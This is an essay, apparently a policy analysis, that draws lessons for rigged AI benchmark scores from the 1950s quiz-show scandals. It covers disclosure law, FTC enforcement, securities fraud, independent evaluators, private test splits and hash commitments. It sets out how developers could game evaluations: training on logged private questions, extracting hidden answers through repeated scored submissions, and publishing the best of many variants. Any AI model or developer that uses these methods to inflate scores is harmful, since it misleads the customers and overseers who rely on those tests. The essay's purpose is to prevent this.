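Most people pay little attention to sponsorship notices, and the companies that have to publish them prefer it that way. During the debates on the 1927 law, Representative Emanuel Celler wanted stations to label paid material "advertising", a label everyone would have understood, but Congress settled for "paid for" or "furnished". In 1944 the FCC planned to require those words, but after consulting the broadcasters' lawyers it let commercial sponsors give just their own name or their product's. Some sponsors tried to disclose even less, and in 1950 the FCC ruled that "sponsored by the Sink Man" did not identify the company to listeners.

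AI developers could use similar tricks, such as thanking unnamed "industry partners" for their support. Even a clear notice can get lost when others copy a score into a sales presentation or comparison table. Short, standard wording would help, and so would requiring anyone who republishes a score commercially to include the notice, as in section 508.

Such a chain still depends on people who may prefer to keep quiet. In 2003 a clothing company said it had paid the winner of *American Idol* to wear its jerseys on the air. According to the press report that Kielbowicz and Lawson cite, the show's producers had banned such deals and didn't know about this one. A developer that has secretly obtained test questions is even less likely to report itself. Disclosure rules mainly affect people who are willing to leave something out but not to lie about it. Such people probably far outnumber outright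 cheats. If a cheat did file a false notice, investigators would at least have a specific statement to check.

### Forcing companies to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. Broadcasters had weak grounds to object to section 317 because they used public airwaves under a federal license. The postal law it was modeled on also attached a condition to a government benefit. Congress had given newspapers and magazines very cheap postage, and in 1912 it required those that used it to label paid articles as advertisements. Publishers argued that this violated the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1913, reasoning that a publisher who disliked the condition could pay the ordinary rate.

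AI developers don't hold federal licenses or receive reduced postage rates, so a disclosure law for them needs another justification. The most likely one comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court held that the government may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they are selling, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Requiring disclosure that OpenAI paid for a test of its own model, or of how many variants a developer tried, should easily meet that standard.

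Rules that require a company to state its opinions are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the reports required controversial judgments rather than simple facts about a product. A developer might raise the same objection to the parts of SB 53 that require it to explain what it considers a catastrophic risk and how it would respond. University researchers who publish a benchmark without selling anything would have an even stronger objection, since *Zauderer* concerned advertising.

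Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by copying the postal bargain. An agency that buys AI models could refuse to consider any test score without a full notice. A developer that wanted to keep its arrangements private could still sell to someone else.

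## The case for relying on existing law

A criminal ban and a disclosure rule both needed an act of Congress, but Attorney General William Rogers doubted in December 1959 that Congress had to do very much. In his report to Eisenhower, he argued that the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had enough authority to end "most, if not all" of the deception. He thought it premature to ask for substantial new laws before the agencies and the industry had shown what they could do under existing law. The equivalent view about AI is that a false test score is already false advertising or fraud, so officials should start by enforcing the laws they have.

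### Rogers's plan

His legal argument began with the station license. A broadcaster could use a scarce frequency for up to three years at a time, and in return had to serve the public interest. The courts had held that a station could not hand this duty to a network or an advertising agency, so it was responsible even for a rigged quiz that it had only relayed.

Rogers rejected the objection that a rule against fake contests would be censorship, which the Communications Act forbids. He said such a rule had nothing to do with anyone's taste, religion or politics, and that no court had ever found an FCC action to be censorship. He added that the FCC could have carried out the same investigation as the House subcommittee. A federal court had confirmed in 1957 that the FCC could subpoena independent producers, even though it had no power to regulate them. If Rogers was right, the FCC could have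 questioned Enright a year before Congress took up the case.

The Department of Justice suggested four steps that the FCC could take without new legislation:

1. Require stations to take reasonable steps to ensure that any contest they presented as honest really was, and perhaps to announce any help that contestants received.
2. Require stations to find out about payments to their employees for putting things on the air, and to announce them.
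3. Require stations, and the employees who chose what to broadcast, to report their interests in any business that the programs promoted.
4. Pick some license renewals each year for a thorough check, as the tax authorities do with returns, and compare what the station had promised with what it had broadcast.

Rogers also suggested a way to reach the producers, who held no licenses. A station would have to get a warranty from its network that a contest was what it purported to be, and the network would have to get one from the packager. The warranty might include liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that a party must pay for breaking the promise, without the other side having to prove its losses. Under such a contract, Barry and Enright would have owed money as soon as anyone could prove they had rigged *Twenty-One*.

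Rogers wanted the FTC to investigate rigged demonstrations in commercials across the industry and to draw up an advertising guide with the broadcasters. He also wanted it to bring cases against stations, as well as advertisers, over false advertising of food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics.

He asked Congress for only two changes, and neither would outlaw rigging quizzes. One would make it a crime for a station's employees to take undisclosed payments, and the other would let the FCC impose milder penalties than taking away a license. If all this failed, he said, Congress might let the FCC regulate the networks directly and let the FTC seek a court order against any deceptive advertising while a case was pending.

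### What the agencies had done with their powers

Rogers's own evidence makes it hard to share his confidence in the agencies. The FTC took 17 months to close its file on *The Big Surprise*, and by then the show had gone off the air. The staff had accepted a sworn denial from the producer, who had the most to hide. The FTC's chairman, Earl Kintner, testified that the agency had followed normal procedure and that it usually got less than a sworn denial.

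The FCC did no better with Hilgemeier's affidavit about *Dotto*, which arrived on July 31, 1958. It wrote to CBS, which answered that it had known nothing about the rigging, had canceled the show and would watch its programs more closely. The FCC took no further action and did not question Hilgemeier, the other contestants or the producers. When the New York grand jury asked for the affidavits and for testimony from a commissioner, the FCC refused because it had not finished a general study of the networks.

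Each agency could also argue that the shows were someone else's responsibility. Kintner called the FTC's jurisdiction over them "questionable" and said that the FCC was primarily responsible for television. His staff disagreed about sponsored shows in which the program was deceptive but the commercial was not. The FCC licensed stations, not producers. According to Broadcasting (1960), the House subcommittee's report found that the FTC did have power over rigged shows, but three Republican members dissented and asked for a law giving the FTC clear jurisdiction. A fourth Republican, John Bennett, thought the FTC had the power and should have tested it.

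License renewals were the occasion on which the FCC was supposed to check a station's record. Commissioner Ford said in August 1959 that six employees reviewed the applications and that each took about five and a half hours. There were about 5,300 broadcast licensees, and each had to renew every three years, so the work for each employee came to:

5,300 ÷ 3 × 5.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,620 hours a year

That is most of a working year for a review that Ford said involved "no real examination" unless something looked wrong. The staff had no time for the thorough checks Rogers proposed. Television Digest (1960) reported that when thousands of stations answered the FCC's payola questionnaire in January 1960, four staff members were sorting the replies but not yet reading them. By May, it reported, the FCC was planning a complaints and compliance division of 25 people, if Congress would provide $300,000. The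 agencies needed more money, even if Rogers was right that they didn't need much new law.

They also needed a reason to change their habits. Popular Electronics' *Showdown for the FCC?* (1960) noted that the FCC had not refused to renew a license since 1932. The FTC had notified the FCC of more than 100 cases of misleading advertising since 1957, but the FCC had not asked any of those stations to explain itself at renewal time. When asked how the FCC decided whether a station had served the public interest, Doerfer admitted that "there isn't much policy."

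### A penalty too severe to use

Rogers blamed some of this inaction on the penalty. The Communications Act expressly provided only one penalty for a station that failed the public, permanent loss of its license, which the FCC had called a "death sentence". Losing the license would ruin the owner and might leave local viewers with one fewer channel. Few people would have thought that fair for a station that had merely relayed a quiz from New York.

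The networks were the companies best placed to notice the rigging, but they were even harder to punish. Since about 1943 the FCC had controlled them only indirectly, through conditions on their stations' licenses like the one Ford proposed. It could also consider a network's conduct when the stations the network owned came up for license renewal, but then it would have to threaten to deny several licenses at once.

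The severity of the penalty explains why the FCC renewed almost every license, but not why nobody there interviewed Hilgemeier, which they could have done without penalizing anyone. *Popular Electronics* suggested a less flattering explanation. The commissioners were political appointees who needed reappointment, and they were under pressure from members of Congress, many of whom had owned interests in stations.

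In 1960 Congress took Rogers's advice about milder penalties, but only after a fight. Harris's bill would have let the FCC suspend a station's license for ten days, and a Senate bill would have allowed 90. In the House debate, opponents said that suspensions would break advertising contracts and that fines would let the FCC intimidate stations or censor them indirectly. One congressman tried to cut the maximum fine from $1,000 to $200. According to Broadcasting, Bennett objected that the bill punished stations for the misconduct of the networks but did not regulate the networks themselves.

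The final act left out suspensions and network licensing. It let the FCC grant shorter licenses to stations it had doubts about and fine stations for violations in the previous year. The FCC could demand at most $10,000 in one notice, about an eighth of what *The $64,000 Question* cost Revlon in a week. Congress rewrote the section on fines in 1978 to cover "persons", not just licensees, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law.

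Despite Rogers's advice to wait, Congress included section 509 in the same act. The FCC had not wanted to wait either, and had drafted criminal bills to cover producers, directors and others who did not hold licenses.

### False scores as false advertising

Calder, the imaginary developer that trained its model on stolen test questions, faces more risk under existing law than Enright did. The federal wire fraud statute had covered schemes carried out over television since 1952, but only those meant to obtain money or property. Viewers watched *Twenty-One* for free, so it was hard to identify any money or property the producers had taken from them. Rogers wrote that his department was looking into prosecutions under existing federal laws, but no fraud case followed. Calder's customers, by contrast, pay for its model and may have chosen it because of the score.

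The simplest law to apply is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, but not that anyone meant to deceive them. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024) warns companies that "Testing after the fact isn't enough." So Calder could not defend the word "unseen" by saying its marketing department had believed it.

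The FTC worked out part of this law in response to the quiz scandals. Its officials claimed that complaints about deceptive television advertising rose from about 20 a month to about 1,000 after the news broke, according to *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!*, a paper on the advertising industry of the time. The agency had no jurisdiction over programs, so it turned to rigged demonstrations in commercials. In October 1959 it accused General Motors and a glass manufacturer of filming through an open car window and telling viewers that they were looking through the manufacturer's glass. In another commercial, Colgate-Palmolive's shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it clean at once, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass sprinkled with sand.

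Colgate-Palmolive argued that the cream could soften sandpaper, given a long soak. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC in 1965, holding that an advertiser may not tell viewers they are watching a genuine test when they aren't, even if the product can do what the advertisement says. Under this ruling, Calder could not defend itself by saying that it would have come first anyway, though it might be able to under section 509. Telling customers that the problems were unseen would still be deceptive.

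The FTC has recently brought several cases about the accuracy of AI products. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of only 53 percent, which is barely better than guessing if about half the texts were written by people. The company had allegedly trained the underlying model only on academic writing. The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work and to email its customers about the settlement. CyberScoop reported that Workado must also keep its test data and submit to monitoring, and that it did not admit wrongdoing.

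The FTC cited a benchmark in its case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The company said its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. But its algorithms were not among the 100 best ranked by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory that tests such software, according to the complaint quoted in Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The company also said it had trained its software on millions of faces, when it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC made its order final in January 2025.

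The closest case to one about a false benchmark score was a state settlement. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a measure it had devised itself, and the state concluded that the figure was probably wrong. Pieces denied breaking the law but agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them.

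Nobody accused these companies of rigging a benchmark, and no US agency appears to have brought a case about a leading developer's benchmark score. But the legal argument in such a case would be much the same, and Calder's claim of "unseen" is more clearly false than IntelliVision's claim of "one of the highest".

The penalties are a bigger problem. Rogers noted in 1959 that most of the FTC's orders were meant to prevent deception rather than punish it, and this is still largely true. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for violating the order that follows. It can sometimes get money in a settlement. In August 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service, according to the FTC (2026). That sum would be trivial for a large developer. By the time an order became final, the false score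 would already have misled people, and Calder would probably have replaced the model.

The FTC also has wide discretion over what to pursue. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning companies that they might deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the agency should concentrate on protecting consumers. A law broad enough to cover both shaving cream ads and AI outputs altered to comply with state law would certainly cover test scores, but enforcement depends on who runs the agency.

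### Investors and customers

Securities law carries much heavier penalties. It prohibits knowingly or recklessly making a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor in connection with the sale of shares. This applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI completed purchases by itself, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. If this is true, people secretly did the work credited to the AI, much as Freedman secretly gave Van Doren his answers. The charges of securities fraud and wire fraud each carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under section 509.

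A benchmark case would be harder to win. The difference between zero and near-complete automation is clearly significant, but Calder inflated its score by only four points. Prosecutors would have to convince a jury that investors cared about the four points, or at least about the move from second place to first. If Calder's pitch to investors showed the ranking on the opening page, that might be enough to convince the jury.

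Customers could sue for breach of contract. A specific score in a sales document can count as a warranty, but a boast such as "the best model for your business" does not. However, software contracts often exclude promises made outside the contract, and they usually cap the seller's liability. The customer would also have to prove a loss, and a bank, for example, would find it very difficult to show how much money it lost because a model's score on a mathematics test was four points too high.

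Rogers's warranty would solve much of this problem. A large customer could require the developer to promise in the contract that it did not train on the tests it cites, and to pay a fixed sum if that is false. An evaluator could ask for the same promise before it shares any questions, which would have been better than the verbal agreement between OpenAI and Epoch. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts refuse to enforce a penalty.

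The False Claims Act already provides something stronger when the customer is the federal government. A company that knowingly uses a false statement to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the proceeds. If an agency bought Calder's model because of the score and lost $5 million as a result, Calder would owe $15 million before penalties, and the employee who exposed it could receive between $2.25 million and $4.5 million. Stempel and Hilgemeier had no prospect of a reward that size, which might well persuade an engineer to risk a career.

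All these laws protect people who are buying something. They are much less useful when a developer rigs a safety test and the only people deceived are its own directors. Even if the developer published the result, these laws might not apply, because a false statement generally has to matter to the buyer and customers might not have cared about the result. The new state transparency laws fill part of this gap for the largest developers.

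### No license to lose

A developer in the United States does not need a license to train or release a model. Rogers could treat honesty as a condition of using a scarce frequency, but AI companies hold no comparable privilege that the government could threaten to take away. They also face no renewal every three years at which an official might compare their promises with their record.

The European Union doesn't license models in advance either, but it has given the European Commission many of the powers the FCC lacked. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide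 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply directly to the company that builds and tests the model. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model, and it only has to show negligence. It therefore doesn't have to accept a sworn denial the way the FTC did in 1958, and it can choose a penalty more serious than a letter but less severe than one that would destroy the company.

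However, the Act is mainly about risk, and a rigged mathematics score would not in itself violate it. The duty to carry out safety evaluations applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer might dispute how far the Commission can investigate early tests. To avoid ending up like the FCC with its six employees, the Commission will need enough specialists to use its powers.

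Rogers's argument that the deception itself is mostly illegal already still holds. It is more convincing for AI than it was for television, because a developer that lies about a score is usually trying to sell something. His enforcement plan applies less well to AI because it depended on licenses. But one of his proposals, an FTC investigation of the whole industry, would require neither a license nor a new law. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. It did so in September 2025, when it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested the effects of their companion chatbots on children. A similar order could ask developers which test questions they had seen before each release and how many versions they had tried. If the FTC checked the answers against the companies' records this time, Congress would know how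 common rigging was before it wrote a law against it.

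## The case for taking the questions away from those who profit

A criminal ban, a disclosure rule and a fraud suit all leave the same people in charge of the test. Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, told the House subcommittee in 1959 that the danger of fraud on big-money quiz shows would always be too great, however carefully anyone policed them, according to Time's *Show Business*. He had already taken them off his network. The structural argument about AI starts from the same doubt about policing and concludes that if a developer profits from a score, someone else should write the questions, keep them and run the test.

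### What the networks changed

In October 1959 Stanton announced that CBS would stop showing "games whose major appeal is the winning of large sums of money", and canceled *The Big Payoff*, *Top Dollar* and *Name That Tune*. NBC refused to follow. Time reported that NBC meant to keep its quizzes and make them honest, because "millions of Americans like and want them". NBC also suggested that CBS, to be consistent, would have to drop panel games with tiny prizes, such as *What's My Line?*

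CBS's record was a little better than Stanton's testimony implied. Television Digest (1959) reported that CBS had dropped a daytime show, *For Love or Money*, in January 1959 after network staff discovered that someone was manipulating a device called the "dancing decimal machine". So a network could sometimes catch cheats by watching for them, but a machine is much easier to inspect than a private conversation between a producer and a contestant.

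Late in 1959 CBS also set up a program practices department under Joseph Ream "to assure that broadcasts were what they purported to be", according to the company's annual summary, quoted in Television Digest (1960). Networks came to rely on such departments, usually called standards and practices, to monitor their game shows. CBS also capped winnings at $25,000 and ABC at $20,000, while NBC let each show's producers set a reasonable limit. CBS kept a cap, which had risen to $125,000, until 2006.

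The caps on winnings made cheating less tempting for contestants, but contestants had not started the rigging. Any effect on producers was probably indirect, since a show with a $25,000 limit was unlikely to draw the audience that had made *The $64,000 Question* worth rigging.

The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, added a rule to its voluntary television code requiring any quiz presented as a genuine contest to be one. Its president, Harold Fellows, told the FCC that a record 378 television stations subscribed to the code by January 1960 and that the association was increasing its monitoring, according to a summary of his testimony in Broadcasting (1960). But a station that broke the code could lose only its Seal of Good Practice, which the Department of Justice noted was not much of a sanction. A station that lost the seal kept its license and its viewers,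 and the penalty didn't affect the packagers who had rigged the shows, since they had no seal.

Sigurd Larmon, an advertising executive, went further and proposed giving an outside body some responsibility for the honesty of programs. Stanton had "grave misgivings" and doubted that CBS could hand outsiders responsibility for its programs "without sacrificing our integrity", according to Television Digest (1959). The heads of ABC agreed with Stanton. NBC's leaders generally supported Larmon, but then announced that they would choose an advisory committee of prominent citizens themselves.

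The public may not have minded letting the networks regulate themselves. In a Gallup poll that one network commissioned, most people wanted stricter regulation of television. Two-thirds of those people thought the networks should be responsible for it, and only a fifth preferred the government.

### A new owner with the same interest

The networks had been taking control of programs from sponsors since the mid-1950s, for commercial reasons. They began to license programs themselves and sell the commercial breaks to several advertisers, whereas previously a single sponsor had licensed a whole program. In *Fifties Television*, Boddy (1993) argues that the scandal sped up this change and gave the networks a public-spirited reason for it. He quotes the historian Kent Anderson, who concluded that "the strong sponsor gave way and the networks increased their power enormously."

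People who sold programs to the networks resented the networks' growing control. The producer David Susskind told the FCC's staff that the networks had used "the national horror at the quiz show scandals" as an excuse to take complete control. Frederick Ziv, who made filmed series, sold his company in 1959 and later explained that the networks had begun to demand a share of his profits and approval of his scripts and casts. Both men had lost business to the networks, so their accounts may reflect some bitterness.

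The networks were no more neutral than the sponsors, because they sold advertising time at prices that depended on the size of the audience. An advertising director at the electronics company Philco said in December 1959 that no amount of moralizing would persuade an advertiser to pay as much for a rating of ten as for a rating of thirty. In 1965 the FCC's staff found at most a slight difference in advertisers' influence between network programs and independently produced ones. The industry's pre-tax profits had risen from $172 million to $222 million in 1959, the year of the hearings.

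Boddy's evidence is mostly about censorship and dull programming, and the networks' takeover may have done more good in preventing rigging. Unlike a packager, a network owned stations and could lose their licenses, and its standards staff did not depend on the success of any one show. After 1959 the networks could also no longer blame packagers for rigging, though the Department of Justice pointed out that they could have taken precautions against it all along, even on shows that other companies produced.

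The columnist Walter Lippmann wanted to remove the interest in ratings altogether. He called television "the prostitute" of merchandising and proposed a publicly subsidized network to compete with the commercial ones. Congress began to fund public television in 1967. Alongside the commercial networks, viewers now had a broadcaster that did not have to sell their attention to advertisers.

### Keeping the questions secret

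The simplest way to take control of an AI test away from the developer is to split the test. The evaluator writes, say, 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, publishes half for practice and keeps the other half private. This prevents both ordinary contamination and the kind of coaching that Freedman gave Van Doren.

A large gap between the two halves also suggests that a model has memorized the public questions. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 500 public questions and 70 percent on 500 private ones. The uncertainty in that ten-point gap is:

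standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 2.7 points

The gap is 3.7 times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 private questions, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. A useful private split therefore has to be fairly large, and it has to be as hard as the public one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave each of the 17 areas of Thai law 29 or 30 of their 500 withheld questions, and built the public practice set the same way.

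Their test's answers could also leak even if the test itself stayed secret, because they built the questions from decided court cases and copied the reference answers from the judgments. A developer could train a model on published judgments without ever seeing the test, and the model might then reproduce the outcome of a case from its training data instead of working it out.

Some evaluators publish their questions and withhold only the answers. This gives little protection if developers can submit answers as often as they like. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a developer could submit a full set of guesses, then change one answer and check the score. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and trying one of the two remaining options reveals the right answer. A developer could extract all the answers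 to a 400-question test in at most 801 submissions. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or rounding the scores.

### When the developer owns the computer

The most serious leak happens when the evaluator runs the test. If it sends 500 private questions to the newest model from Calder, the imaginary developer, Calder's logs will contain them all. The logs won't contain the answers, but Calder could pay experts to write them. The first score would still be valid because the model had finished training before the questions arrived, but Calder could train its next model on the questions and answers, which could inflate that model's score.

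Calder could also recognize the evaluator's account and give its questions more computing power than customers get. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this. The evaluator could avoid it by buying access under another name, as restaurant critics do when they book tables, but only once the model is on sale.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI on visual puzzles, keeps two hidden sets for this reason. It uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models, accepting that the models' developers could see it. It saves the fully private set for a competition in which entrants hand over their programs and the organizers run them without an internet connection.

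The National Institute of Standards and Technology has long done something similar with facial recognition. Companies send in their software, and the institute runs it on its own computers with photographs the companies have never seen, which is why its ranking was such good evidence against IntelliVision. An evaluator can do the same with any AI model whose developer lets people download it. But the leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers, and a stolen copy could harm them far more than a bad score.

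An evaluator that cannot get the model onto its own machines can change the questions for each round, so that questions Calder logged in March are of little use in September. LiveBench, started in 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent mathematics competitions, papers and news. In robotics, the evaluator can vary the task automatically. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scatters up to 25 randomly chosen objects around the table in some simulated tasks, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing one scene.

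Fresh questions make it harder to compare scores over time. If the new questions are easier, every new model seems to have improved. The evaluator can correct for this by running some older models on the new questions, if their developers still offer them. Neither secret nor fresh questions stop a developer from entering 27 variants of a model and publishing only the highest score, which partly reflects luck.

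### Sealing a test that nobody can read

A private test creates a new opportunity for rigging, because the evaluator could quietly swap questions to suit a favored developer. Programmers have a standard defense against this, called a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, like a fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the text. The evaluator uses it as follows:

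1. It writes the questions and computes a hash of each one.
2. It publishes the hashes before it tests any model.
3. It runs the test and publishes the scores.
4. Later it shows the questions to an auditor, or to everyone, and they recompute the hashes. If the strings match, the questions are the original ones.

James Snodgrass's sealed and postmarked letter worked in much the same way, since nobody had to read it until the hearing.

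In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a test of whether AI models discriminate by race or sex when they screen job applicants, decide on loans or assess patients. They published a file that lists the size and makeup of their private split, the rules for building it, a hash for every item and another for the whole file. They say this lets an outsider confirm, without seeing any items, that the split existed before any entry was scored, has the stated makeup and has not changed since.

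That is slightly too strong. The hashes do fix the items in advance, but an outsider can't tell from them how many items concern loans or whether the evaluator used those items to score a model. Someone still has to open the file and check, though one trusted auditor could do it. Publishing both the hashes and the construction rules also creates a risk. If the rules leave few enough possibilities, a developer could generate likely questions and see which ones match. Adding a random string to each question before hashing it prevents this.

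If the producers of *The $64,000 Question* had sealed the questions before choosing the contestants, and then drawn questions by an honest lottery, they could not have tailored them to a contestant. But as *Time* observed, the bank that held the questions had only the producers' word that no one else had seen them. A hash of an AI evaluation question has the same limitation, because it can't show whether the question has stayed secret, only that it hasn't changed.

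To detect leaks, Morla and colleagues put a canary in every private item, an unusual string of characters that appears nowhere in the public set. If a model can reproduce the string although its developer never had access to the private items, the items have probably leaked. A careful thief would delete the string first, so a canary is better at catching accidental leaks than theft.

They also label each result on their leaderboard by how thoroughly it has been checked. For a "verified" score, the organizers run the private split themselves. For a "trace-only" score, they recompute the result from the developer's saved records. For a "self-reported" score, they have only the developer's word that it followed the procedure. All the results in their own paper are self-reported, since they submitted the entries themselves. They are candid about this, but they have not yet shown the strictest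 level working.

### Evaluators who do not need the developer's money

Keeping questions secret does little good if the person keeping them works for the developer. RoboDojo's organizers have put a nonprofit foundation in charge of the leaderboard and say that academic partners will help run it without commercial funding or sponsorship. This removes the most obvious pressure, the kind that OpenAI could put on Epoch AI over FrontierMath, but not every connection to developers. *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) discloses that one of the people who built its test of computer architecture works for Google DeepMind, whose models it evaluated. Developers often want to hire the experts who can write hard questions.

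An evaluator could instead take money from many developers, much as the networks replaced one sponsor with several. This may work better for AI rankings than it did for television, because developers compete and each has a reason to complain if the evaluator favors another, whereas the sponsors all wanted bigger audiences. But every developer wants to pass safety tests, so they share an interest in lenient standards, and for those tests money from many developers may be no better than money from one.

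Governments can fund evaluators with taxes. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States soon set up a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both have tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. They can also hire people with security clearances to write weapons questions that no university could safely store.

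Governments have interests too. The British department that runs the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services. That same year, the American center reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The findings may have been accurate, but a national testing body is least convincing when it compares its own country's products with a rival's. Having bodies in several countries run the same sealed test would help.

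### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to make outside testing routine. Signing is voluntary, but developers can follow the code as an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose violation can bring heavy fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. Before releasing one, a developer must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it for severe risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models and protect what they learn. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead if it looked for a qualified evaluator early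 enough and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also promises not to train on their questions or the model's replies without permission, and not to retaliate if they publish their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. The first promise addresses the problem of Calder's logs, although an evaluator would struggle to prove that a developer had broken it. The second gives evaluators more freedom than they have under OpenAI's contracts, which require the company's approval before publication.

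But the developer still chooses who tests the model before release. Larmon's outside body would not have let the networks pick their own examiner, and a regulator could likewise assign each AI developer an evaluator from an approved list. The code also doesn't cover ordinary rankings, so a developer can sign it and still write and run its own mathematics test and announce the score.

### Cost, access and trust

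Good private tests are expensive to write. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,547 multiple-choice questions in *QUARCH* that an AI model had drafted, a total of more than 4,600 reviews for that part alone. An evaluator who replaced the questions every year would pay for this work every year. Running a test can also be expensive. Morla and colleagues cite researchers who spent close to $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, or about $1.84 a run, though Morla and colleagues' own test costs less than $10 a model. These sums are small for a large developer but not for a university. A regulator could charge developers a fee and pass it on to evaluators, so that developers funded the evaluations without choosing the evaluators.

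Evaluators also depend on developers for access. If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer may give the next model to someone else, or offer three days for a test that needs three weeks. Public funding does not solve this while access remains voluntary. The European Commission can demand access to a model, so it depends less on the developer's goodwill. An evaluator without this power can at least publish how long it had, which version it tested, and what it asked for but did not get.

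Developers reasonably reply that outside testing creates security risks. Hackers have good reason to target an evaluator that holds an unreleased model or a collection of hard questions about biological weapons. Testing on the developer's premises reduces the risk that the model will be stolen, but lets the developer see more of the test. That may be the better choice for dangerous skills, since a stolen model could do more harm than a leaked question.

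The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't correct a test they can't read. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had the whole benchmark. Mistakes in a private benchmark could survive for years, and new mistakes appear as the world changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3 percent of the legal citations in part of their earlier benchmark had gone out of date in two years. Grading adds more errors. In a sample from *QUARCH*, an AI judge agreed with human experts about written answers 85 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 91 percent.

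Independent reviewers can read the questions under a promise of secrecy, but a few people will miss things that thousands of users would notice. Morla and colleagues relied on three practitioners, one in each field, for their private and public profiles combined, and the three agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty ratings. A better answer for most tests is to publish each set of questions after replacing it. Anyone can then check the old hashes, look for mistakes and recalculate the scores. An evaluator can't publish questions about building a weapon, so those tests will always need reviewers whom both the public and the developers trust.

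## Whether exposure punishes rigging by itself

The big-money quizzes had been off the air for almost two years when section 509 became law in September 1960. Their disappearance without a statute is the best argument for leaving rigged AI tests to the market. The argument is that a developer won't fake a score because it knows it will lose its customers if caught.

People made the same argument about the quizzes while the rigging was going on. TIME's *Scandal of the Quizzes*, published just after *Dotto* collapsed, recalled why most viewers had trusted the shows: a fix would have put large sums at risk and required many people to keep quiet, and one crooked show would have cast suspicion on all the others. Suspicion did spread to the other shows within weeks, but the threat of exposure had not stopped the producers from rigging *Twenty-One* for more than a year and a half. It is harder to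 say whether exposure punished them, because the shows were in trouble before anyone exposed them.

### The audience was already leaving

*The $64,000 Question* had lost more than a third of its television rating almost a year before the *Dotto* story broke. A rating is the percentage of homes with a set that are tuned to a program. In December 1955 the research company Nielsen gave the quiz an average rating of 47.2, according to The Pittsburgh Press. The quiz drew 73.9 percent of the homes watching anything in that half hour. By autumn 1957 its rating was 30.8, according to Broadcasting (1957). The number of homes watching fell less, from 15.1 million to 12.4 million, because millions of families had bought their first set in the meantime.

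The surviving figures come from different services, so only figures from the same service can be compared safely. The summer figures are from Broadcasting (1957), which reported both months together.

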